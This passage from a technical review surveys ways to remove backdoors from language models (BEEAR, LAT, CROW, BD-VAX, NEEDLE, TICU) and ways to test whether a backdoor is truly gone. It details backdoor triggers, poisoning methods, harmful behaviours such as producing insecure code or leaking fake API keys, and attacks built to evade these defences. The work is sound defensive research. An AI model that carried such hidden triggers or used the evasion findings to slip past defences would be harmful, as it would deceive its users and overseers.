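$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta^{*}),\, y_i^{s}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_j^{p})),\, y_j^{p}\big).$$

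In the main experiments the procedure worked like this:

1. Set a perturbation to zero. It covers the last five token positions at layer 9, because the end of the prompt has the most influence on the answer.
2. Entrapment: take 150 harmful prompts and adjust the perturbation by gradient descent until it reliably makes the unwanted answers more likely and the safe ones less likely.
3. Removal: hold the perturbation fixed and train the weights on the safe answers, together with 100 ordinary conversations.
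4. Start again with a new perturbation, and stop when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of how helpful its answers are, settles down.

The defender cannot measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger, so the stopping rule is based on helpfulness instead. Unlike LAT, BEEAR sets no explicit limit on the size of the perturbation.

For seven of the eight models, the unwanted answer was the single word "Sure", and the safe answers were the refusals the model itself gave when the prompt had no trigger. One word is enough because a model that begins by agreeing tends to continue. Cod's entry in the trigger contest relied on the same tendency and targeted only the first few tokens of harmful answers.

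In tests on one model, helpfulness collapsed without the ordinary conversations, and about 50 of them were enough to preserve it. Layers 9 to 12 worked best across the eight models. With some other layers, the attack success rate did not fall below 25% within 15 rounds.

#### Results on eight backdoors

Five of the models were versions of Llama-2-7B-chat that attackers could produce by fine-tuning on their own data. Four of these were trained on just 107 harmful instructions, half of them with a trigger. Two more were the "CalatheaOrnata" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" models from the contest. The last was Mistral-7B with a copy of the *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor.

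For the first seven models, GPT-4 rated the answers to 120 harmful requests that BEEAR had not used in training. The success rate is the share of triggered answers with the worst possible rating. For the code backdoor, the success rate is the share of 17 programming tasks on which CodeQL, a tool that scans code for flaws, found a vulnerability.

| Trigger | Success rate before | Success rate after |
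|---|---|---|
| 12-token phrase at the end | 83.33% | 4.17% |
| SUDO at the end | 75.83% | 5.83% |
| 12-token phrase at the start | 76.67% | 7.50% |
| SUDO at the start | 80.00% | 5.00% |
| 60-token paragraph at both ends | 81.67% | 0.00% |
| CalatheaOrnata | 95.00% | 0.83% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 91.67% | 0.83% |
| The year 2024 | 47% (8 of 17) | 0% (0 of 17) |

The numbers depend somewhat on the judge. A simpler test, which counts an answer as harmful if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, gives 2.50% for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" after BEEAR. The list includes common phrases such as "never" and "is not", so this test can miss harmful answers. The code result comes from only 17 tasks. A model that still wrote insecure code on 16% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of passing all of them.

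Helpfulness scores rose in all eight models, but the backdoor training had badly damaged some of them. The model with "SUDO" at the start scored 3.62 on MT-Bench before BEEAR and 4.23 after, still below the original Llama chat model's 6.37. Training on ordinary conversations probably repaired part of this damage, so the increase doesn't show that BEEAR would improve a healthy model. The stopping rule also relied on MT-Bench, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss losses in abilities such as reasoning.

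The BEEAR paper also compares its method with a search for trigger strings in the text itself. When the trigger was a 12-token phrase at the end of the prompt and the search assumed that length and position, the search lowered the refusal-phrase success rate to 6.55%, close to BEEAR's 5.00%. The search took 22.7 hours, while BEEAR took about 0.1. When the phrase was at the start and the search still looked at the end, the rate was 79.16%, compared with BEEAR's 8.33%. BEEAR also perturbed only the end of the prompt, but it did so at layer 9, by which point attention has already carried information there from the start. This is good evidence for searching activations when the defender doesn't know where a trigger goes.

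### Separate and shared perturbations

A separate perturbation for each prompt gives the adversary far more freedom than one shared across prompts. For a 50-token prompt in Llama-2-7B, targeted LAT at four layers can adjust $4 \times 50 \times 4{,}096$ numbers, or about 819,000. BEEAR adjusts $5 \times 4{,}096$, or about 20,000, and must use the same values for every prompt. With equal bounds and the same perturbed positions, separate perturbations can do at least as much harm as a shared one, because the adversary could choose the same perturbation for every prompt.

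Training against perturbations that cause more harm does not necessarily remove a backdoor better. Suppose each of 100 prompts has its own direction in activation space along which one unit of change raises the chance of a harmful answer by 3. The backdoor's direction is the same for all the prompts, and one unit of change along it raises that chance by 2. Assume that all these directions are at right angles and that the adversary can move the activations by one unit in total.

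When each prompt has its own perturbation, the best one moves 0.83 along that prompt's own weak point and 0.55 along the backdoor. When all prompts share a perturbation, the best one moves 0.99 along the backdoor, because each weak point helps on only one prompt in a hundred. Sharing therefore filters out weaknesses specific to single prompts and leaves those common to all of them, which a universal trigger must also exploit.

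The same filter is a drawback if a backdoor shifts different prompts in different directions, because the average shift may be close to zero. An adversary optimised separately for each prompt can still find these shifts. Several triggers in one model could cause a similar problem, although BEEAR searches again after each round of training and might find them one after another.

Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that shared attacks might better target the main mechanisms behind harmful outputs, but they did not test this. Both studies repaired two of the same contest models, which allows a rough comparison. With the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" trigger present, the average reward was 2.75 after BEEAR and 2.52 after DPO with LAT. BEEAR left almost no difference between clean and triggered rewards, while LAT left a difference of about 1.5. But the studies also differed in training data, loss and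 the number of perturbed layers, so shared attacks may not explain these results.

### Later tests of BEEAR

Other researchers, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), found large gaps in BEEAR's protection. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* reports their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two kinds of data poisoning. For example, in a dirty-label attack on a film-review classifier, the attacker adds the trigger to negative reviews and labels them positive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that are already positive, so every label is correct, but the model still learns to associate the trigger with "positive".

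BEEAR reduced the average success rate of the dirty-label backdoors from about 98% to 17.3%. For the clean-label backdoors, the rate fell only from about 95% to 90%. BEEAR also failed against clean-label backdoors outside classification, with success rates between 68.9% and 93.4% after its use on a dataset of harmful requests.

To explain the difference, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of more interpretable features. They took the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor in a Gemma model trained to classify news. In dirty-label attacks, 27 to 35 of these were active mainly when the poisoned model received the trigger. In clean-label attacks, only 10 to 16 were, and 23 to 26 also took part in normal processing. When a backdoor shares its features with normal processing, there is less of a separate trigger signal for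 a perturbation to imitate. This is consistent with BEEAR's failure, though the two kinds of attack could differ in other relevant ways.

BEEAR's effectiveness can also depend on the type of trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), BEEAR greatly weakened a backdoor modelled on BadNets, an early attack that uses a fixed trigger, but severely damaged the model's usefulness. A backdoor triggered by a writing style still succeeded 58.59% of the time. A style is spread through the whole prompt, so its effect may be less uniform than that of a fixed string.

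BEEAR may depend on the model already refusing harmful requests reliably. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reproduced the method and found it stable on Qwen models, but on Llama models the result varied with their safety training. This is probably because BEEAR uses the model's own untriggered answers as examples of safe behaviour. If the model sometimes agrees to harmful requests, some of these examples are unsafe, and BEEAR trains the model to imitate them.

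Attackers can also design backdoors to avoid the shift that BEEAR searches for. The same survey describes EmbedX, an attack that limits how far the trigger moves the activations, and reports that BEEAR offered almost no protection against it in the original EmbedX experiments.

### A solution to the "Sleeper Agent" problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that their results suggest LAT "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". Their evidence covers an important part of that problem, because the main experiments used no information about the triggers and plain DPO failed on the same models and data.

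However, the defender knew a great deal about the harm. The researchers call their knowledge of the backdoor's response vague because they trained on a separate set of harmful texts instead of the model's own triggered answers. But those texts came from the Anthropic-HH harmlessness data, the same dataset Rando and colleagues had poisoned to create the backdoors. A real defender's examples would probably match the attacker's aims less closely.

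The backdoors also suited the method because their triggers stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, as a jailbreak does. An adversary that pushes any safety-trained model towards harmful answers is therefore likely to disturb the same mechanism, whether or not it finds the part that responds to the trigger. This advantage is absent for a backdoor that inserts flaws into otherwise useful code, because that backdoor doesn't suppress refusals.

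BEEAR's test on the copied code backdoor comes closer to the original problem, but there the defender had even better information. The researchers took the 1,000 examples of unwanted code from the 5% of the attacker's dataset that they had held back from backdoor training. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may work poorly when the defender's idea of harm differs greatly from the attacker's, for instance if the defender trains against jailbreaks and the backdoor produces particular web addresses. The file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues, which made an agent download and run a script, is a similar case. A defender could write suitable examples if they suspected this behaviour, but would have to guess if they knew only that the model might be compromised.

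All the models in both studies also had fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Sleeper Agents* and the later Llama replication report conflicting results on whether backdoors persist more in larger models. LAT would therefore not necessarily do worse on a larger model, but its success at 7 billion parameters is a poor basis for predicting how well it would work.

The rewards also don't show whether LAT removed the backdoors or only suppressed them. Elsewhere in the paper, Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support but do not confirm the idea that LAT removes the circuits responsible. They have released repaired copies of several backdoored models, so other researchers can test whether the old triggers can be made to work again.

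## Other removal methods and what the defender must know

Targeted LAT and BEEAR help only a defender who can guess what harm a backdoor would do. Some other removal methods need no such guess, while others need the trigger itself. These requirements matter as much as how well a method works, because someone who downloads a suspicious model may have only its weights.

*Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 existing methods by whether the defender needs clean data from the model's intended task, knowledge of the attacker's output, or knowledge of the type of task (classification or text generation). A defender using BEEAR must know the attacker's output and the type of task. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) requires none of the three, although it uses some general-purpose clean text.

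A simpler scale is based only on what the defender knows about the backdoor. Like CROW, BD-VAX (Li and Kim, 2026, *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*) assumes no such knowledge. NEEDLE (Kim and colleagues, *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*) starts from a known trigger. TICU (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*) was developed for text classifiers and starts from a trigger that the defender knows or has estimated.

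| Method | Knowledge of the backdoor | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | None | Ordinary examples |
| Untargeted LAT | None | Ordinary examples, a layer and a perturbation bound |
| CROW | None | Ordinary examples |
| BD-VAX | None | Ordinary examples and invented backdoors |
| Targeted LAT | The kind of harm | Harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts |
| BEEAR | The kind of harm | Harmful prompts with safe and unwanted answers, and ordinary conversations |
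| TICU | The trigger, or an estimate of it | Labelled clean examples |
| NEEDLE | The trigger and where it goes in the prompt | Ordinary prompts, and harmful prompts that the model sometimes refuses |

The methods marked "None" still rely on assumptions about backdoors in general. Untargeted LAT assumes that a bounded perturbation can imitate the trigger. CROW assumes that triggers disturb the flow of activations from layer to layer, and BD-VAX assumes that an attacker's backdoor resembles ones the defender can make.

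### Methods that need no knowledge of the backdoor

CROW builds on the observation that a trigger makes a model's activations change abnormally between one layer and the next. It fine-tunes the model on clean examples with a penalty on such changes. Leaving out averaging constants, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \alpha \sum_{k} \big(1 - \cos(h_k,\, h_{k-1})\big),$$

where $h_k$ is the residual stream after layer $k$ and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The cosine is 1 when two successive layers' activations point in the same direction, and 0 when they are at right angles. CROW computes the penalty after slightly perturbing the word embeddings in a direction that increases the inconsistency. It is therefore a relative of LAT, with an adversary that tries to make the layers disagree instead of making the answer wrong.

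This penalty falls mostly on sudden changes. A backdoor that turns the activations through 90 degrees in a single layer adds 1 to the sum. The same turn made in 18 steps of 5 degrees adds only about 0.07. The penalty also applies equally to turns that serve arithmetic or instruction-following, so a large $\alpha$ may damage useful abilities.

BD-VAX looks for the parts of a network that change when it learns a backdoor. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the procedure was:

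1. Make six pairs of copies of the suspicious model. Train one copy in each pair on 500 clean examples. Train the other on clean examples plus 500 that contain an invented trigger and response.
2. For each pair, subtract the weights of the clean copy from those of the backdoored copy, $\Delta_j = \theta_j^{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_j^{\text{clean}}$. The subtraction should cancel most of the changes that come from ordinary fine-tuning.
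3. Combine the six differences and select the 35% of channels in the feed-forward components that look most suspicious.
4. Suppress these channels, then repair the model by fine-tuning it on 200 other clean examples.

This procedure never uses the real trigger or response. But it selects 35% of the channels, which is too many to isolate one backdoor, so BD-VAX relies on the final fine-tuning to restore whatever else those channels did.

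In ProtoPurify, Chen and colleagues use similar weight differences but collect them in advance so that a security service can reuse them. They found that differences from several attacks and trigger types tend to point in related directions. ProtoPurify averages these differences, or extracts their main components, to form several "prototypes" and chooses the one that best matches the suspicious model. It then shrinks the parts of the model's weight update that align with this prototype, mostly in the deeper layers. The researchers report attack success rates below 10%, with less than a 3% loss of ordinary performance. The method appears to need the weights from before the attacker's training, since it works on the update rather than on the weights themselves.

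### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues found that teaching a model to ignore one trigger can also disable others. They suggest that a defender could plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore it, in the hope that an attacker's backdoor would disappear too. The defender would still need a trigger for this method, but not the attacker's.

Whether this works depends on how similar the two removals are inside the network, which the researchers measure on text containing trigger $b$. For each removal, a list of numbers, $\bar{d}$, records how far it has moved the activations of every attention head and feed-forward component. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) compares the list for removing some other backdoor, $b'$, with the list for removing $b$ itself:

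$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b} = \big\|\bar{d}_{b'} - \bar{d}_{b}\big\|_1.$$

Suppose a network has three components and removing $b$ moves them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0. A removal that moves them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0 has a distance of 0.2, while one that moves them by 0, 0 and 0.6 has a distance of 1.2. Remaining attack success tended to be lower when the distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models. Part of this correlation may arise because the researchers included every training step, and both quantities tend to fall during any successful removal.

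The attack success rate stayed high until the distance fell to a critical value, then dropped sharply, so a removal that comes only fairly close may give almost no protection. A defender cannot check how close it came, because calculating the distance requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

The Gaperon results are encouraging because its French and German backdoors date from pretraining, while Bouger and colleagues added the others later. Removing the later lower-case backdoor weakened the two older ones. If a defender plants a backdoor and then removes it, this could therefore also weaken one that an attacker inserted at a different stage. General test scores hardly changed during removal.

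All the triggers in the main experiments consisted of three unusual words, so a model might simply have learned to ignore strange words in the middle of a text. In one limited check, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing this emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor. They also note that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual internal changes.

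Huang and colleagues found similar spillover in tool-using agents with two to four backdoors. Across these agents, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others (87%). But the researchers had installed these backdoors together, which may have made them more alike than a defender's backdoor and an attacker's would be. A defender also wouldn't know whether an unknown backdoor had survived.

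### Deleting a known backdoor from the weights

NEEDLE edits the weights directly and needs no training. Kim and colleagues assume that the defender knows the trigger and where to insert it, and so can run the model with and without it:

1. Run 100 prompts in both forms. At each layer, average the activations over the tokens of the responses and subtract the ordinary average from the triggered one. Remove the part of this difference that is parallel to the ordinary average, and scale the rest to length 1. The result is the backdoor direction $b$.
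2. Compare activations from 100 responses in which the model refused a harmful request with 100 in which it complied. Use the average difference and the three main directions of variation around it to form a four-dimensional refusal subspace, with the directions as the columns of a matrix $R$.
3. From layer 12 to layer 34, edit the matrices through which the attention and feed-forward components write to the residual stream, so that they no longer write anything along $b$.
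4. After editing each layer, adjust its feed-forward output by regression to correct any change that earlier edits have caused in the refusal subspace.

The simplest way to carry out step 3 would be to replace each matrix $W$ with $W - b\,(b^\top W)$. For a backdoor that made Gemma insult the user, this cut the success rate from 100% to 5.5%. But the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully also rose by 14 percentage points.

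Harmful answers increased because the backdoor direction $b$ overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse. Suppose $b$ has a cosine of 0.4 with a refusal direction, and a harmful request makes a layer write a vector of length 10 along that refusal direction, so the vector's component along $b$ is 4. Simple deletion subtracts $4b$, which removes $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$ from the refusal signal and leaves 8.4. Similar losses can occur in every edited layer, until the model no longer refuses some requests.

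NEEDLE avoids this loss by subtracting along $u$, the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal subspace:

$$u = b - RR^\top b, \qquad W^{(1)} = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|_2^2}.$$

Since $b^\top u = \|u\|_2^2$, the edited matrix writes nothing along $b$. Since $R^\top u = 0$, what it writes in the refusal subspace stays the same, so the refusal signal in the example remains at 10. The change elsewhere is larger than with simple deletion by a factor of $1/\|u\|_2$, which is about 1.09 for an overlap of 0.4 and about 1.96 for an overlap of 0.86.

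Preserving a single refusal direction was not enough to protect refusals. The insult backdoor on Gemma had an average overlap of 0.11 with the main refusal direction but 0.40 with the four-dimensional subspace. An edit that preserved only the main direction raised harmful responses by 11.6 points, compared with 5.8 for NEEDLE. To test whether the other three directions affect refusals, Kim and colleagues deleted them from one layer's activations as the model answered harmful requests it had previously refused. The refusal rate fell from 95.3% to 26.6%. Random changes of the same size lowered it only to between 64.1% and 74.2%.

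The backdoor direction also depends on where the defender measures it. On Gemma, simple deletion left the attack success rate at 100% when the direction came from only the last token of the prompt, but reduced it to 5.5% when the direction was averaged over the whole response. On Qwen, using the last prompt token left a rate of 9%, so the best position may vary between models.

### NEEDLE compared with methods that know less

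Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on their backdoored versions of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Each backdoor made the model insult the user, refuse an ordinary request or insert a fake API key into code when the prompt contained a trigger, which was either the word "BadMagic" or a statement of the current year. Combining the three behaviors with the two triggers gave six attacks on each model. They compared NEEDLE with CROW, BD-VAX, fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, and fine-tuning on the same examples with the trigger inserted into each prompt.

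| Defence | Mean ASR, Gemma | Mean ASR, Qwen | Capability loss, Gemma | Capability loss, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50% | 99.08% | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.25% | 65.42% | −0.77% | −2.00% |
| CROW | 5.00% | 63.25% | 14.80% | 4.49% |
| BD-VAX | 37.58% | 27.75% | −1.64% | −3.89% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger | 29.42% | 29.58% | −0.70% | −1.90% |
| NEEDLE | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.48% | 0.72% |

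A negative loss means that the scores improved. The researchers measured losses relative to the backdoored models, some of which the attack had already damaged. Qwen's average score on five general tests was about 64% with an insult backdoor and about 70% with either of the other two backdoors. Some of the apparent gains from fine-tuning therefore probably come from repairing this damage.

NEEDLE had the lowest mean success rate on both models, but its user knew the trigger, while the users of CROW and BD-VAX did not. The baselines did not include BEEAR or any form of LAT, so the comparison doesn't show how NEEDLE would rank against them.

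Success rates differ widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. This table gives the rate for each behaviour, averaged over the two triggers, with Gemma's result before Qwen's.

| Defence | Insults | Refusals | API key in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 11.25% / 1.75% | 100% / 95.75% | 96.50% / 98.75% |
| CROW | 0.75% / 5.50% | 13.00% / 93.00% | 1.25% / 91.25% |
| BD-VAX | 7.75% / 1.00% | 84.00% / 28.75% | 21.00% / 53.50% |
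| Fine-tuning with the trigger | 0% / 0.50% | 0.50% / 0.50% | 87.75% / 87.75% |
| NEEDLE | 1.75% / 1.50% | 3.25% / 13.50% | 0% / 0% |

Even clean fine-tuning removed most of the insult backdoors, so almost any removal method would appear to work in a study that tested only those.

CROW worked on all three behaviours in Gemma but mostly failed on refusals and code in Qwen. In Gemma it also did the most damage. With one of the code backdoors, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74% to 32%. Harmful responses rose by almost 20 points on average across the six attacks. CROW used a learning rate five times as high as the fine-tuning baselines, so the consistency penalty may not have caused all of this damage. High learning rates did similar damage in the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*. Kim and colleagues had also adapted CROW to models that may not suit its recommended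 settings.

Fine-tuning with the trigger almost completely removed the insult and refusal backdoors but left the code backdoors nearly intact, probably because of the missing-gradient problem. The code backdoors activate only when a prompt contains the trigger *and* asks for code, but the repair examples were general instructions. Adding the trigger to a request for a recipe doesn't make the model produce the API key, so training has nothing to correct.

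NEEDLE did not have this problem because the researchers measured its backdoor direction on coding prompts. Its perfect score on the code backdoors therefore reflects the researchers' extra knowledge of when those backdoors activate, as well as a different removal method. Fine-tuning on coding prompts that contained the trigger would have been a fairer comparison.

Refusal backdoors were the hardest for NEEDLE to remove because they use much of what NEEDLE is designed to preserve. They were especially hard to remove in Qwen, where the overlap between the backdoor direction and the refusal subspace averaged 0.86. Fine-tuning with the trigger reduced the backdoors' success rate further than NEEDLE did but made the models less safe. In Qwen with the year trigger, it raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.2% to 18.7%, compared with 2.9% after NEEDLE.

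Across six attacks, NEEDLE raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of 4.0 percentage points on Gemma and lowered it by 3.7 on Qwen. One insult backdoor accounts for the improvement on Qwen, where the rate fell from 57% to 28%. On the other five Qwen models, the rate rose by an average of about 1.2 points.

Additional tests suggest that NEEDLE also works on larger models and on backdoors trained into all of a model's weights rather than a few added ones. It reduced the success rate of an insult backdoor in Gemma-3-12B from 100% to 0.5%. In 4-billion-parameter models with all weights changed, it reduced the rate to 5% and 2%. These tests again used the easiest behaviour. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only synthetic backdoors with explicit triggers, and none designed to evade this kind of edit.

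### When a removed trigger produces a different error

Even with poisoned examples, a defender may not be able to repair the model properly. A common approach, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the attacker's answer less likely on these examples but doesn't specify which answer should replace it.

Suppose a news classifier receives a business article containing the trigger and gives "Sports", the attacker's chosen label, a probability of 0.90. It gives "World" 0.06, "Business" 0.03 and "Science" 0.01. Gradient ascent lowers the score for "Sports" and raises each other score in proportion to that label's current probability. The score for "World" therefore rises twice as much as the score for "Business", and "World" may become the new answer. The attack success rate falls to zero, but the trigger still causes an error. Chapagain and colleagues call this trigger shifting.

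TICU instead trains the model to treat an input $x$ and its triggered version $x^t$ alike. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1 D\big(p(x),\, p(x^t)\big) + \lambda_2\big(1 - \cos(h(x),\, h(x^t))\big) + \lambda_3 \|\theta - \theta_0\|_2^2.$$

Here $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities, and $D$ is the sum of the KL divergences between the two lists in both directions. The cosine term makes the hidden activations more similar, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ close to their starting values $\theta_0$. In the example, the model would learn to give the business article the same probabilities with the trigger as without it.

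The defender doesn't need to know the trigger at first but does need the poisoned training data. Chapagain and colleagues grouped training examples by their internal representations, treated suspicious small clusters as poisoned, and looked for words or sentence structures that were unusually common in them. Someone with only the finished weights can't do this. The researchers did not measure how accurately this step found the poisoned examples, so they cannot separate its errors from those of TICU.

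To detect trigger shifting, they inserted triggers into all the test inputs and compared the model's accuracy with that of a model retrained on clean data alone. TICU did better than the strongest baseline in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In one test on film reviews, its accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 0.36 points, compared with 12.10 for the best alternative. But the alternative's result varied greatly between runs. TICU also labelled 20% of the triggered negative reviews as positive, compared with 6% for the alternative.

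TICU also failed badly in some cases. On a Mistral news classifier with a rare sentence structure as the trigger, its accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model. The best baseline did no better. All these tests involved classification, and it is unclear how well the method would work for a chat model, where many answers to the same prompt can be correct.

### Recovering the trigger first

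NEEDLE would be more widely useful if a defender could find the trigger from the weights alone. Kim and colleagues suggest combining NEEDLE with detection methods, including a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). The scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, and it runs the model without training it.

The scanner relies on two observations about poisoned language models. The models tend to memorise their poisoning examples, so a defender can sometimes get a model to reproduce text that contains the trigger. The trigger also leaves distinctive patterns in the model's attention and output probabilities, which help the scanner distinguish it from the rest of the recovered text.

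The scanner probably can't detect some backdoors. *BadEdit* and the edits by GPT-6 Astra wrote backdoors directly into the weights, so those models may not have memorised any poisoned text for it to recover. *MetaBackdoor*'s length triggers do not correspond to any particular string. A defender who inferred the length rule could still run NEEDLE's comparison on short and long versions of the same prompts, but the resulting direction might also include whatever the model normally uses to process long inputs.

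An incomplete trigger may be enough in some cases, since Microsoft found that fragments can activate a backdoor. The defender would still have to discover which kinds of prompts the trigger works on. If a scanner recovered "BadMagic" from a model with the API-key backdoor and the defender tried it only on general questions, the model would answer normally and the trigger would look like a false alarm. A model may also contain several backdoors, and deleting one backdoor's direction would affect the others only to the extent that they share it.

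## Telling removal from suppression

After a repair, a developer might claim that the known trigger no longer works, that related triggers no longer work, or that the mechanism linking trigger and behaviour is gone. Only the last is a claim of removal, and it needs different evidence from the other two.

| Claim | Test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The known trigger no longer works | Attack success rate with the trigger present | Other inputs may still activate the backdoor |
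| Related triggers no longer work | Attack success rate with fragments, rewordings and strings found by search | The right variant may be missing from the test |
| The mechanism is gone | Brief retraining on a few triggered examples | The model may learn the behaviour afresh |
| The mechanism is gone | Inspection of activations with and without the trigger | The signal may lie where nobody looked |

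Many backdoors use abilities that the defender wants to keep, so removing a backdoor means removing the link from the trigger to the ability. For example, a model whose trigger switches its output to French should still be able to write French after the repair.

These tests work best when the trigger is known, so they mainly help researchers who planted a backdoor themselves and want to know what a repair method did to it.

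### Trying related triggers

Altered triggers can activate a backdoor, as can the fragments that Microsoft found. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) trained models with the trigger "James Bond". Reversing the words to "Bond James" greatly reduced the attack success rate, but "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" still worked fairly often. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), different trigger words also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

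The amount of spillover varies between models. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, planted a backdoor that makes a model output a malicious command. Versions with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters both produced the command every time the original trigger was present. Across 20 different suffixes, the smaller model produced it 60.4% of the time and the larger one 12.9%. A test with related triggers is therefore more informative for some models than for others.

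Passing this test does not guarantee that the original trigger has stopped working, since some of the *Sleeper Agents* models learned to ignore inexact versions of the trigger but still responded to the exact one.

Testers can also search for a variant of the trigger that works on the repaired model. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* for image classifiers repaired with five methods. They learned small changes to triggered pictures that imitate the effect of retraining the model on poisoned data. These changes raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on average, without altering the repaired model's weights.

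The same changes rarely worked on models that had never had a backdoor, which suggests that they revived something left over from the original attack. But an earlier version of the search found changes that also fooled clean models, as ordinary adversarial examples do, so the researchers added a penalty for changes that worked on a thoroughly repaired model. The search therefore selected changes that were unlikely to work on clean models, which makes their failure there weaker evidence.

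*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) used a similar test on repaired traffic-sign classifiers, re-optimising the trigger with unlimited queries to the model. The paper's own defence kept the attack's success rate below 50% in half of the cases. A defence that does well against the original trigger can still leave the model open to an attacker who adjusts that trigger.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

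Retraining tests rest on the view that fine-tuning rarely changes the abilities a model learned in pretraining. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue for this view in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. Instead, they argue, the model learns a small transformation on top of those abilities, which they call a wrapper. If an ability computes $C(x)$ and the wrapper is $g$, the fine-tuned model computes $g(C(x))$, so its outputs change although $C$ is still there.

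In one of their experiments, for example, they pretrained a small transformer to count the letter "a" in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that always had exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned model, it went back to counting "a". A linear classifier could also recover the number of "a"s from the model's hidden activations.

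They then retrained fine-tuned models on the original task. If the old ability had survived, relearning should be quicker than learning the task without it. In the "a" and "b" experiment, the model relearned to count "a" in about 3,000 steps, while a control with a different starting point took 4,500. In other versions, the model had practised counting "b" more often during pretraining, and relearning took 100 to 1,000 steps.

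A test with small story-writing models is closer to backdoor removal. The researchers fine-tuned models to stop writing stories with plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they trained a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists.

| Steps of retraining | One fine-tuned model | Control that had never seen twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
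| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The figures are the share of stories with a twist. The two models behaved alike at the start, but the fine-tuned one recovered much faster. Its advantage had disappeared after 3,000 steps, so a longer test would not have shown the difference.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) supports the wrapper account with evidence from a larger language model. The circuit the base model used to track objects in a text was still present in three fine-tuned versions and did the same job, though the study covered only one task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites this work and the study by Jain and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes, which would explain why a small amount of further training can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

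Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that such studies chose tasks the models could already do. They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on mathematical tasks that the models did poorly. The components of the relevant circuits stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did, and new circuits appeared. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) discusses a related finding that retraining only a model's output layer was not enough for good performance on mathematical reasoning.

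These objections show that fine-tuning can build new mechanisms, but not that it destroys old ones, as backdoor removal requires. The learning rate is a more direct limit on the wrapper account. Jain and colleagues studied fine-tuning at rates well below those of pretraining, and within that range, higher rates altered the original ability more. The Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents* is consistent with this, since the rates that stopped the triggered behaviour were unusually high.

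### Relearning deleted knowledge

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that two models can behave almost identically while only one retains a hidden ability. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a second on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs nearly matched, even on Korean text.

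When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a randomly initialised network to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. All three models behaved the same way before this training, so a test of outputs alone could not have told them apart.

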